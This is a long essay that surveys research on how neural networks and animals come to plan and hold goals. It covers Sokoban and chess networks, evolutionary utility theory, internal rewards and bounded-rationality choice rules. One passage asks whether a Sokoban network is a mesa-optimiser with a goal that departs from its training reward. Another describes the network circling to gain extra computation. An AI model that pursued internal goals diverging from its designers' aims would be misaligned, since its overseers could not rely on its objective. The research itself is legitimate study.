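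A transformer trained on few tasks memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples it was shown. One trained on more tasks used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing. A large enough transformer trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn new ones. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled 74% of digits under a new scrambling and 62% of images from a clothing collection it had never seen, compared with about 10% for guessing.

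In these experiments, variety in the training tasks drove the change, not a shortage of parameters. A shortage should have made small networks change first, but only the larger transformers did. Kirsch and colleagues also trained a plain classifier that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, but it never generalised to new ones. It had no examples to learn from, so when it ran out of storage it failed at the remaining tasks. The change also required a large working state, which is the information a network can carry from earlier examples to its next prediction. Across several designs, success at learning new tasks depended much more on the size of this state than on the number of parameters.

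*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler problem, for which it is possible to calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect general learner would predict. A task consists of eight hidden numbers. Each example has eight inputs and one output, which is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their hidden numbers, plus some noise. The memoriser keeps a list of all the training tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the examples so far. The general learner uses ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the hidden numbers directly from the examples.

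An eight-layer transformer changed its behaviour between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, more training on the same tasks brought its predictions closer to the memoriser's, while with more tasks it brought them closer to those of ridge regression, even though memorising would have scored better on the training tasks.

Task variety caused the change here, but a shortage of capacity did help by reducing the variety needed. A transformer with half as many layers and half the width changed over between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised that threshold. Weight decay lowered the larger network's threshold but also made its predictions worse.

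But the networks do not seem to have been full when they switched to the general method. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 8 bits each. The larger transformer has roughly 1.6 million weights, which could hold more than 5 million bits at 3.6 bits each. Comparing every task on the list with the examples also takes computation, so the network may still have been unable to use such a list. But the estimate suggests that something other than lack of room favoured the general method, and Raventós and colleagues suspect a bias in training itself. Ridge regression also differs greatly from goal-directed search, because it minimises an error with a formula, without comparing plans or taking actions.

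### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a target square. The worker cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban using only rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the game (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). Their design, called DRC, keeps its memory in grids that match the layout of the board. It updates this memory several times before each move and carries it over to the next. A version with three layers, run three times per move, solved 99% of new levels.

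At first, the only evidence that this network plans was behavioural. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A lookup table would not benefit from the delay, but a set of rules of thumb might, if the network needed several passes to apply them.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network using probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the worker would later arrive there and from which direction. Both performed far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.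 These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the worker, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They then added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory of the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the first step of the long route. The worker took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and the box took it in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the worker and 4% to 32% for the box. After the network stood still for five steps, its plan was a better predictor of its later actions. During training, the network began to benefit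 from extra time at about the time its plans became readable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult levels with a DRC network of 1.29 million parameters. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the alternative directions worked. Giving the network six extra steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

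They also noticed that the network often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every move lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the circling with that action. The network had got around its limit on computation per move by making extra moves.

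Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, and 59 of them hold its routes. A high value on a square in the "right" map, for instance, means a box there should go right. Learned connections extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping what the 59 maps had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Cutting the connections between two competing directions left both routes active.

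The two papers disagree about whether this is search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that it isn't, because the researchers found no value attached to each plan and no mechanism for choosing between plans. The 2025 paper found such a mechanism. The network develops alternative routes in parallel and keeps the strongest, rather than building one complete plan after another and scoring each, as a chess program would. That seems close enough to count as internal search, with the strength of a route serving as its score.

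### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The full program also runs a conventional search, but they examined only the network, which proposes a move after a single pass through its layers. They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

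Their main causal test was activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input and measures the effect on its output. Patching the activity for squares that pieces would move to later in the correct line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The network was therefore using information about future moves. They did not test whether it compared different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot from position to position. The test of extra thinking time has no equivalent here, because the network processes each position in a single pass.

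The network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles where the network finds the solution partway through its computation but then gives a different answer, and concluded that learned habits had overridden the look-ahead.

### Whether shortage produces planning

Guez and colleagues varied the network's size and the number of training levels. With 10,000 training levels, the larger network did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller network with one layer and one pass per move. So the smaller network relied more on the particular levels it had seen, which is the opposite of what you would expect from a simple storage argument.

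The larger network could probably have memorised solutions to those 10,000 levels. A typical solution takes 30 moves at 2 bits each, so 10,000 solutions take 600,000 bits. At the rate for language models, the network's 1.29 million parameters could hold over 4 million bits, though that rate may not carry over to this design. Solutions to the full training set of 900,000 levels would take 54 million bits and could not fit, so storage was short in the main experiment. But the network already generalised well with 10,000 levels, when storage was probably sufficient. The larger network also does about three times as much computing as the smaller one, so comparing them does not show whether storage or computing made the difference.

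*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that use roughly the same amount of computation per move but arrange it differently, at several levels of computation. Some had many layers in sequence, while others had few layers with more work in parallel. Sokoban networks that carried their memory from move to move did best with two to four layers. Networks without such memory performed worse at every level of computation and needed more layers. At the highest level, their performance was still improving at sixteen layers.

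Probes helped explain the difference by showing that a two-layer network with memory began each level with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. The two performed almost equally well. A network can therefore plan even with a tight limit on sequential computation per move, as long as it can carry an unfinished plan over to the next move. Anokhin and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear when every decision needs an immediate answer or the memory is too small to hold the plan. Larger budgets also improved both kinds of network.

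Language models show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether models choose "a" or "an" to suit a noun they have not yet written, such as "accountant". Larger models did better. Altering the internal features representing the coming noun changed the probability of the correct article, so the models were using those features. Some models that did badly had such features too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that even when a probe can clearly detect information about later words inside a model, that information may not affect what the model writes. Whether it does depends on the model's size and design.

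None of these experiments found that shrinking a network made it plan more. Varied tasks reward planning, but a network needs enough computation and working memory to do it. Judging from the arithmetic for 900,000 levels, a shortage of storage may still help prevent memorising, but nobody has isolated that effect in a network that plans.

### Whether the planner has a goal of its own

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, and that it settles whether such agents exist. Part of their evidence is that the network computes something different from what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the strength of a route in the network's memory does not reflect its length. The network usually takes short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer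 of two paths.

This gap between the training objective and the internal scoring is real but harmless, and it is weaker evidence that the network has a goal of its own. The target squares are part of the network's input, like the grid robot's destination. The network has learned to move boxes to whatever squares look like targets, which also earned the reward in every training level. Like the agent that learned to reach red doors, it may be following the target's appearance or something else that accompanied it in training, and these experiments never separated the two.

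The successful edits changed routes rather than the network's representation of the target, so they do not directly test for an internal goal. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to such a test in 2024, when they made edits using a probe for the network's next target. These edits had the intended effect in at most 13% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using a probe for the direction of a box. The target probe was also much less accurate, so the network may represent its next target in a form that the probe missed. The 2025 paper identified maps that mainly mark where the targets are. Moving a mark in those maps without changing the board would be a better test.

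## Goals as compact instructions from evolution or a designer

The Sokoban network did not choose its targets, and animals also pursue things they never selected, such as food, warmth and mates. One explanation for such goals is a limit on how much an agent can be told in advance. In 1750 a trading company in Amsterdam could tell a captain to bring back pepper from Java, but not how to set his sails each day, because it could not predict the weather. Building in a goal and leaving the means to the agent may likewise require less instruction from evolution or a designer than specifying each action.

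The economist Arthur Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares two ways to equip an animal to choose between any two of *N* foods. Inborn instructions for every pair require *dN*(*N* − 1)/2 units of resources, where *d* is the amount per instruction. Assigning each food a value requires *c* units per food, plus a fixed amount *C* for the machinery that compares values, for a total of *C* + *cN*. If *c* and *d* are both 1 and *C* is 100, ten foods require 45 units by the first method and 110 by the second. The second method starts to require less at sixteen foods, with 116 units against 120, and at a hundred foods it requires 200 against 4,950. In this example, a shortage of instructions favours consistency because the foods' effects on reproduction already form a single ranking, so one number per food can replace separate instructions for each pair.

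### A rule for unfamiliar food

That calculation applies only to foods that have been around long enough for selection to rank them. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson considered conditions that an animal's ancestors never met. The animal faces a two-armed bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payouts. Each choice yields a rate of consumption, which determines the expected rate of offspring. The payout distributions are new, but the relation between consumption and offspring has held for many generations, so selection can build that relation into the animal as its utility function.

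The function needs only a simple rule, which Vromen describes in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The animal alternates between the two options and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. Once the total passes a set threshold, the animal sticks to the option that is ahead, without ever having estimated a probability.

For example, suppose that expected offspring rise with the square root of the amount of food. One bush always gives 2 berries, and another gives either 5 or none, with equal chances. The second bush gives more berries on average, but its average utility is half of √5, or about 1.12, while the first bush's is √2, or about 1.41. An animal that counted berries would settle on the wrong bush. If the animal totals utilities instead, the first bush's lead grows by about 0.3 on average with each pair of tries.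 With a threshold of 5, the animal commits after about 16 pairs on average and chooses wrongly less than one time in ten. With a threshold of 20, it takes about 70 pairs and chooses wrongly less than once in 10,000. Robson assumes that the choice recurs a very large number of times, so the animal has time for a long trial, and the rule then maximises its expected offspring.

Real animals can come close to this. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. They gave up some food early on to sample both, and came within 5% of the best attainable total.

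Robson also proved a converse, that any rule that is optimal for all distributions must have this same utility function implicit in its choices. The expected utility axioms suggest why. Such a rule must eventually settle on whichever of any two options gives more expected offspring. Its final choices therefore rank all gambles over food by expected offspring, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, essentially only one utility function fits that ranking.

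In the first result, the animal has the function inside it and uses it to choose. The converse establishes only that the animal's behaviour is consistent, and Vromen points out that entirely inborn behaviour can also be consistent.

### Why animals want food as well as offspring

Robson argues that an animal could not care about offspring alone and treat food purely as a means, because no animal has enough offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each once and keeps whichever gave more, choosing at random after a tie, settles on B a third of the time. It can then expect about 1.56 offspring from its choice, compared with 1.67 for an animal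 born preferring A. Fitness also plays out over longer than a lifetime, so organisms have to rely on systems that give feedback sooner, according to *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, derived intermediate goals from imperfect reasoning. Their agent accepts or refuses an option, such as eating something risky to obtain, and each choice has some probability of leading to reproductive success. The agent receives a signal about each probability and must interpret all signals by the same rule, however reliable they are. It assigns a value of 1 to success and may also assign a value *y* to eating. They proved that *y* should be zero only if, in the cases where the agent thinks the two choices are equally good, they really are equally good on average. An agent that interprets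 its signals flawlessly therefore does best by caring only about descendants. If an agent misinterprets its signals, a taste or distaste for eating itself can correct the error.

In one of their examples, eating succeeds with a probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which the agent sees exactly. Refusing always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the agent's signal about refusing is random noise between 0 and 1. When the agent is undecided, eating is better by 1/6 on average, and the best value of *y* is 1/3. This taste for eating raises the agent's overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew refusing succeeds with probability 1/3 would reach 55.6%.

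Built-in knowledge would thus be better than a built-in taste, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes far more easily. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, those with the more useful preference leave more descendants, however complicated the chemistry is. Trial and error would have to get many more things right to produce a brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on health.

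Their reasoning also predicts which fears should be inborn. They compare a swamp where each visit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, but otherwise gives no sign of danger, with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 eaters and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it discover their mistake. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep going back until a snake bites, so an inborn fear of the swamp is more useful.

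In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) distinguish facts that stay constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, from facts available only to the individual, such as where the prey is today. An individual who knew both kinds of fact would need no goal except offspring. If the utility function could depend on every local detail, it could reward exactly one action in each circumstance, and the individual would be an automaton with an immense list of responses. Rayo and Robson think humans fall between these cases. They proved that, if actions have diminishing returns and reinforce one another, among other conditions, the best behaviour results from a utility equal to offspring plus a separate term for each kind of action. Someone with this utility function would give up some expected offspring for more food.

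### Several goals and conflicts between them

Rayo and Robson's terms add up to one number, so an animal with a dozen inborn tastes could still be perfectly consistent. But its consistency would come from adding the tastes together, and the instruction limit does not explain why they should all be combined into one sum.

Samuelson and Swinkels also derive internal conflict. A person may find the same steak on the table or at the end of a dangerous hunt. In their example, going for the steak has the same average chance of success either way, but the chance varies more from hunt to hunt, so the person's own judgement deserves more weight when hunting. The best bonus for eating is 1/8 in the hunt and 3/8 at the table. If the person can have only one taste for steak, selection can produce both figures by setting that taste at 1/8 and adding a penalty of 1/4 for leaving visible food uneaten.

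Such a person may prefer a salad at home to a steak, but prefer a steak to a salad eaten beside a steak. They might even pay to avoid the steakhouse when they are certain they would order the salad. No fixed ranking of meals fits these preferences unless it counts "salad beside a steak" as a separate outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels regard the conflict as a useful response to poor information, so a limit on what natural selection can build into an agent may favour inconsistent preferences over meals.

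### Rewards that differ from the designer's aims

Engineers face a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and designers usually set this reward equal to their own measure of success. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, questioned that habit. They separated the designer's reward, which scores the agent, from an internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Finding the best internal reward for a given agent and environment is known as the optimal reward problem:

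*R*\* = arg max<sub>*R*</sub> E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *h* is the history that results when the agent pursues the internal reward *R*, and *F*(*h*) is the designer's score for that history. The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the best internal reward always does at least as well as the designer's. Sorg and colleagues asked when it does better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird searches for worms in a grid of nine squares, where walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird senses its own position, whether it is hungry and whether it is standing on a worm. It learns a model of its world and can plan any number of steps ahead, but the model represents the world only by what the bird currently senses, so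 the bird cannot take into account which corridors it has already searched.

With the designer's reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or about two in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. The planning bird probably did worse because it kept returning to where it had last found food, and no worm could appear there until it had eaten one elsewhere.

Sorg and colleagues then added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. In the best combination they found, this novelty reward had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of only 0.147. The bird now ate about 14,900 worms in 200,000 steps, compared with about 23,100 for an agent that kept track of where it had searched. The bird did much better by the designer's standard because the new reward made it tour the corridors, which partly replaced the memory it lacked. Its aim stayed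 the same throughout, but kept it moving from place to place.

Another of their experiments let the bird see the worm but varied how far ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. One that could plan eight or more steps ahead did not need an internal reward, because eight steps were always enough to reach the worm. The internal reward was useful only between these extremes. Samuelson and Swinkels' result is similar, because their agent needs a taste for food only while its reasoning is faulty. In both, intermediate goals compensate for a limit, and a more capable agent has less use for them.

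In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues apply the same framework to evolution, with reproductive success as the designer's score. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a way to keep adjusting the internal reward while the agent is running. Such an agent may perform better, but its goal may be less persistent because it can change during the agent's life.

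### Modules and simple heuristics

Vromen mainly objects that Robson considers only two kinds of animal, one with a utility function and a general ability to act on it, and one with a fixed response to everything. Evolutionary psychologists describe a third kind, with many specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which responds to its own cues. They suggest, for instance, that people have a module for detecting cheats, because people apply logical rules more accurately when the task is to catch someone breaking a social agreement. An animal with many modules can behave flexibly, since different circumstances activate different ones. Modules may also be faster and less prone to error than general reasoning on problems that recur. Vromen adds that Robson has no historical evidence that his two kinds of animal ever competed.

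The comparison of resource requirements is also open to question. Vromen sees no reason why inborn behaviour should need a separate instruction for each pair of foods. Robson counts the resources needed to build the machinery that compares values but leaves out those needed to run it, which an animal uses again with every choice.

Robson's rule for the bandit requires an animal to keep an accurate running total, perhaps for a long time. Vromen thinks early animals more plausibly stayed with an option after a satisfying result and switched after a disappointing one. With the two bushes, this works perfectly if the animal counts any utility above 1 as satisfying, because it finds the first bush and stays there. But if the standard is 1.5, the first bush never meets it and the second does half the time, so the animal spends two thirds of its tries at the second bush, which is worse. The right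 standard depends on the local payouts, which the animal does not know.

That partly answers Robson. Vromen accepts that his simpler rule is not optimal, and that a general device could be worth the resources it uses if an animal faced enough new problems. So they disagree largely about how often our ancestors faced new problems rather than old ones. Robson's converse result would apply even to a set of modules, if the set adapted optimally to every distribution. Its choices would fit the offspring-based utility function even if no module contained that function.

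A further objection from Vromen is harder to answer. Robson's model assumes the machinery whose origin it should explain, because its animal can already experience, total and compare utilities when the model begins. The bird in Sorg and colleagues' worm experiment also starts with such machinery, a planner that maximises whatever reward it is given. We can learn a good deal from these arguments about what an agent with this machinery should pursue, but much less about why it would have the machinery.

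### The genomic bottleneck

Animals seem to inherit many complicated behaviours without any obvious goal attached. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador gives learning a role where conditions vary. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

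Such behaviour is difficult to fit into a genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the human genome holds on the order of 10<sup>9</sup> bits, whereas a full list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10<sup>15</sup>. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain. This limit does not apply to a small worm whose genome holds up to about 200 million bits, since a complete wiring list for its 302 neurons takes about 90,000.

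Shuvaev and colleagues modelled the bottleneck with two artificial networks, one small and one large. The small "genomic" network receives labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce its weights. They then used the small network to generate a large one, which they tested without further training.

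The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 parameters. A genomic network 322 times smaller generated a version that was 94% accurate without further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy fell to 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. The generated networks started out more accurate but did not learn faster. Wiring rules from the digit task slightly hindered learning to recognise clothing, but rules from the photographs helped with house numbers when the researchers used them only for the first two layers.

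The genomic network in these experiments passes on a way of classifying images, not a goal. Later work also describes bottlenecks that pass on something other than a goal. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that generated weights keep a simple structure as a network takes on more tasks, while directly learned weights for the newest tasks become harder to compress. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses a bottleneck to pass on rules for how connections change with experience. Limited room for instructions does favour compact ones, but these can describe wiring, a method of learning or a goal.

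### Whether gradient descent faces the limit

Ordinary network training has no genome. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts every weight to improve the score. In the digit experiment, training all 600,000 parameters directly did better than any compressed version. If goals arise only because evolution has to fit its results into a small genome, that reason doesn't apply to a trained network. The storage limit may still apply, since a network can have too little room for its policy.

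Gradient descent also weakens Samuelson and Swinkels' argument for intermediate tastes. Their agent must interpret every signal by the same rule, because selection cannot correct its reasoning case by case. Gradient descent can correct a learned agent's reasoning in any situation that appears often enough in the training data.

Robson's bandit argument is different because it depends on novelty and would hold for a genome of any size. Training cannot build in the right response to conditions that first arise after it ends, and it rewards an ability to cope with new conditions only if it keeps exposing the network to them. A network that always met the same two bushes could just learn which one to visit, but one that met a new pair in every episode would have to learn something like Robson's rule. Similarly, the digit-labelling transformers of Kirsch and colleagues learned to learn only after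 training on thousands of tasks. If a network succeeded with every possible pair of bushes, its choices would be consistent with the reward used in training, whatever mechanism produced them.

The instruction limit does apply to anyone who directs an agent after training. Someone who asks a language model to book a trip may type twenty words and leave hundreds of clicks to the model. The user states a goal because they cannot specify every click, but that goal applies only to that trip, like the destination typed into the grid robot.

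## Consistent preferences as simple rules

Robson counted the resources needed to build a ranking of foods into an animal, but an agent also uses resources each time it applies a ranking. In 1981 an internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. Position would not have affected a travel agent who compared every flight and took the best one. Economists have worked out how many resources such a comparison needs, and whether rules that need fewer must be less consistent. Their answers depend on whether the limit is on memory during a choice, the number of criteria or computing time.

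### Choosing from a list

*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) models the chooser as an automaton that sees the options on a list one at a time and cannot look back. Its internal state is all it remembers of the options so far. The state and the current option determine whether it stops and chooses or goes on to the next option, and what its next state is if it goes on. If the list runs out, it must choose something that was on it. Salant measures a rule's complexity by the fewest states an automaton needs to carry it out, so the limit is on memory within a single decision.

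Satisficing, with the last option as a fallback if none is good enough, needs one state. The chooser stops at the first option that is good enough, so if it is still reading, it has rejected everything so far and has nothing else to remember. Salant also proved the converse, that any single-state rule is a satisficing procedure.

Suppose there are ten possible options, numbered from 1 for the worst to 10 for the best, and the chooser always picks the best one on the list. It can stop as soon as it sees a 10. After any other first option, it has to remember what it saw and continue, because a 10 may follow. If it were in the same state after a 4 as after a 7, and the list then ended with a 1, it could not tell whether to choose the 4 or the 7. Each option from 1 to 9 therefore needs its own state. The starting state can double as the state for 1, which makes nine states in all, or *n* − 1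 for *n* options.

Any rule that ignores the order of a list of ten options needs at least nine states. With only eight, two of the options must have the same effect when they come first. If the chooser stops at both, it takes whichever comes first. If both lead to the same state, the chooser can't tell which one it saw. When the other follows and the list ends, the chooser can be sure only that the last option was on the list, so it takes that one. In both cases, the choice between the two options depends on their order.

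Salant also proved that any rule that ignores order but follows no ranking needs more than nine states. One such rule, from Amartya Sen, is followed by a polite guest who always takes the second-best item on offer. The guest has to remember both the best and the second-best items so far. Another is followed by a diner who applies one ranking if frog legs are on the menu and a different one if they are not.

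Maximising a ranking is therefore the simplest rule that ignores order. This is the most precise version of the idea that limits produce consistency, but it applies only in a narrow range. A limit of nine states rules out the polite guest's rule but allows maximising a ranking, while a limit of eight rules out both. Even with exactly nine states, something other than the limit must make the chooser ignore order, because many order-dependent rules also fit.

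Nine states take only 3.2 bits of memory, but the automaton also needs an instruction for each combination of state and option. Salant's measure leaves out these 90 instructions. The ranking is spread across them, so the chooser, like the chess table, can be consistent without an internal goal.

### The best rules with few states

Salant then asked which rule gives the highest expected utility when the number of states, *K*, is fixed and too small for maximising. The best rule singles out *K* − 1 options to remember and ranks those exactly. It satisfices over the rest, and its standard rises when one of the remembered options appears.

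For example, suppose the ten options are worth 1 to 10, each position on the list is equally likely to hold any of them, and the list has a 10% chance of ending after each option. Picking at random earns 5.5 on average, and maximising with nine states earns 8.69. The best one-state rule earns 8.07 by accepting only a 9 or a 10, unless the list ends.

The best rule with two states earns 8.32. It also accepts a 9 or a 10 at once, but if an 8 comes first, it stores the 8 and waits for a 10. If the list ends before a 10 appears, it takes the better of the 8 and the last option. From the list 9, 8, 3 it chooses the 9. From 8, 9, 3 it chooses the 8, because it passed over the 9 and had no state in which to store it. Moving an option towards the front can therefore get it chosen, which psychologists call a primacy effect. From 8, 3, 9 it chooses the 9 because the 9 comes last, which is a recency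 effect. A longer list can also lead to a worse choice, since the rule chooses the 9 from 8, 9 but the 8 from 8, 9, 3.

No ranking of the ten options fits these choices, yet the two-state rule earns only about 4% less than maximising. Training or evolution that selects agents for their results might therefore put little pressure on them to become consistent, even if a few more states would make them so.

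A chooser can make up for limited memory by taking more time. *Slow and Easy* (Safonov, 2023) describes a chooser that browses without a deadline, meeting the same options again and again at random. Suppose each item may have either, both or neither of two attributes. The chooser prefers items with both, then those with only the second, then those with only the first, then those with neither. In state 1, it checks for the first attribute. If the item has it, the chooser moves to state 2; if not, it moves with a probability of 1 in 100. In state 2, it checks for the second attribute. If the item has it, the chooser takes the item; if not, it takes the item with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

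If the chooser's attention has a 50% chance of jumping to another item at each step, the chooser needs to come across an item with both attributes about twice before taking it. It needs to come across an item with only the second attribute about 100 times, one with only the first about 10,000 times, and one with neither about 500,000 times. The chooser will therefore almost certainly take the best item available, whatever the options are.

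This rule uses six transitions, meaning possible moves from one state to another or to a choice. Safonov proved that the minimum number of transitions for *m* levels of preference is three times log<sub>2</sub> *m*, with the logarithm rounded up first, provided that the attributes suit the preferences. If they don't, the number can grow in proportion to the number of options. Near-perfect consistency can thus require little memory for an agent that can wait.

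### Whether people avoid states

These results matter for people only if keeping track of states is a real burden. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023) tested this with a version of the two-armed bandit. Whichever arm a participant chose first always paid 0.65. The other paid a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1, which the participant could learn by trying it. The best plan is to try the second arm immediately, stay if it pays at least 0.65 and go back if it pays nothing. A participant who does this eventually earns 0.77 per round on average, compared with 0.65 for one who never tries the second arm.

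The plan takes four states if the first choice is random, because the participant has to keep track of which arm came first and what the other one paid. In one version of the experiment, participants had to remember this themselves, and the researchers scrambled the keys and the screen layout so that neither could serve as a reminder. Fewer than half behaved optimally in a typical task. In another version, the computer kept the record, and up to 90% behaved optimally.

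The mistakes were mostly orderly. About 90% of participants followed an identifiable procedure, and when they had to remember the past themselves, most used one with fewer than four states. Some never left their first arm. Among those who behaved optimally, almost all began every task with the same arm, which saves one state without worsening performance. Few did this when the computer kept the record. Banovetz and Oprea also made the task harder in a way unrelated to states, by adding a second task to do at the same time. Participants took twice as long to decide, but their procedures did not change systematically.

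This is strong evidence that people economise on states. In an earlier experiment, reported in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) paid people to carry out rules and found that they would give up money to avoid the more complex ones in future. But the simplified behaviour in the bandit task was often habitual rather than inconsistent. Someone who always stays with the first arm doesn't contradict any ranking of payoffs, because they never learn what the other arm pays.

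Salant and Spenkuch (2025) studied choices among known options by analysing hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players. They assumed that complexity causes errors in judging how good a move is, and confirmed this in an experiment. They then derived different predictions for players who satisfice and players who maximise. The moves fitted the predictions for satisficing and led them to reject maximisation.

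### Choosing by checklist

Salant's chooser has to remember its best option because it sees each one only once. A chooser that can see all the options at once can use a checklist instead. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) defines a checklist as an ordered series of yes-or-no properties. At each step the chooser discards the options that lack the next property, unless all the remaining options lack it. Someone buying a used car might look for cars under a certain price, then for a manual gearbox, then for a sports car, then for an Italian one, and end up choosing an Alfa Romeo.

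Mandler and colleagues proved that anyone who chooses by following a checklist is maximising a ranking, although some psychologists present such procedures as a simple alternative to maximising utility. The choice between any two options depends on the first property on the list that only one of them has, just as the order of two words in a dictionary depends on the first letter that differs. Comparisons of this kind cannot form a cycle.

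A checklist can also be very short. If the options fall into 1,024 classes and the chooser is indifferent within each class, ten binary digits are enough to number the classes from 0 for the worst to 1,023 for the best. The first property on the checklist is that the first digit is 1, the second is that the second digit is 1, and so on. At each step, the chooser keeps only the options with a 1, or keeps all the remaining options if none has a 1. This leaves the options with the highest number, so ten properties are enough. Nine are too few because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible patterns, and a million classes need twenty properties.

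The properties in such a list can be peculiar. With eight classes, the second property belongs to the best two and to the third and fourth from the bottom. If properties like this match nothing visible in the options, a short checklist saves steps but no storage, because the agent has to store ten bits for each of the 1,024 classes, as many as it would need to store each class's place in the ranking.

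The proof also requires an option's properties to stay the same wherever it appears. Shelf position doesn't qualify, because a customer who starts with the cameras on the top shelf can buy different cameras from two shops with the same stock. Each property must also apply to a single option, not to a pair. The car buyer with circular preferences was not using a checklist, because the criterion changed with each pair of cars.

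### In what sense rational agents are quickest

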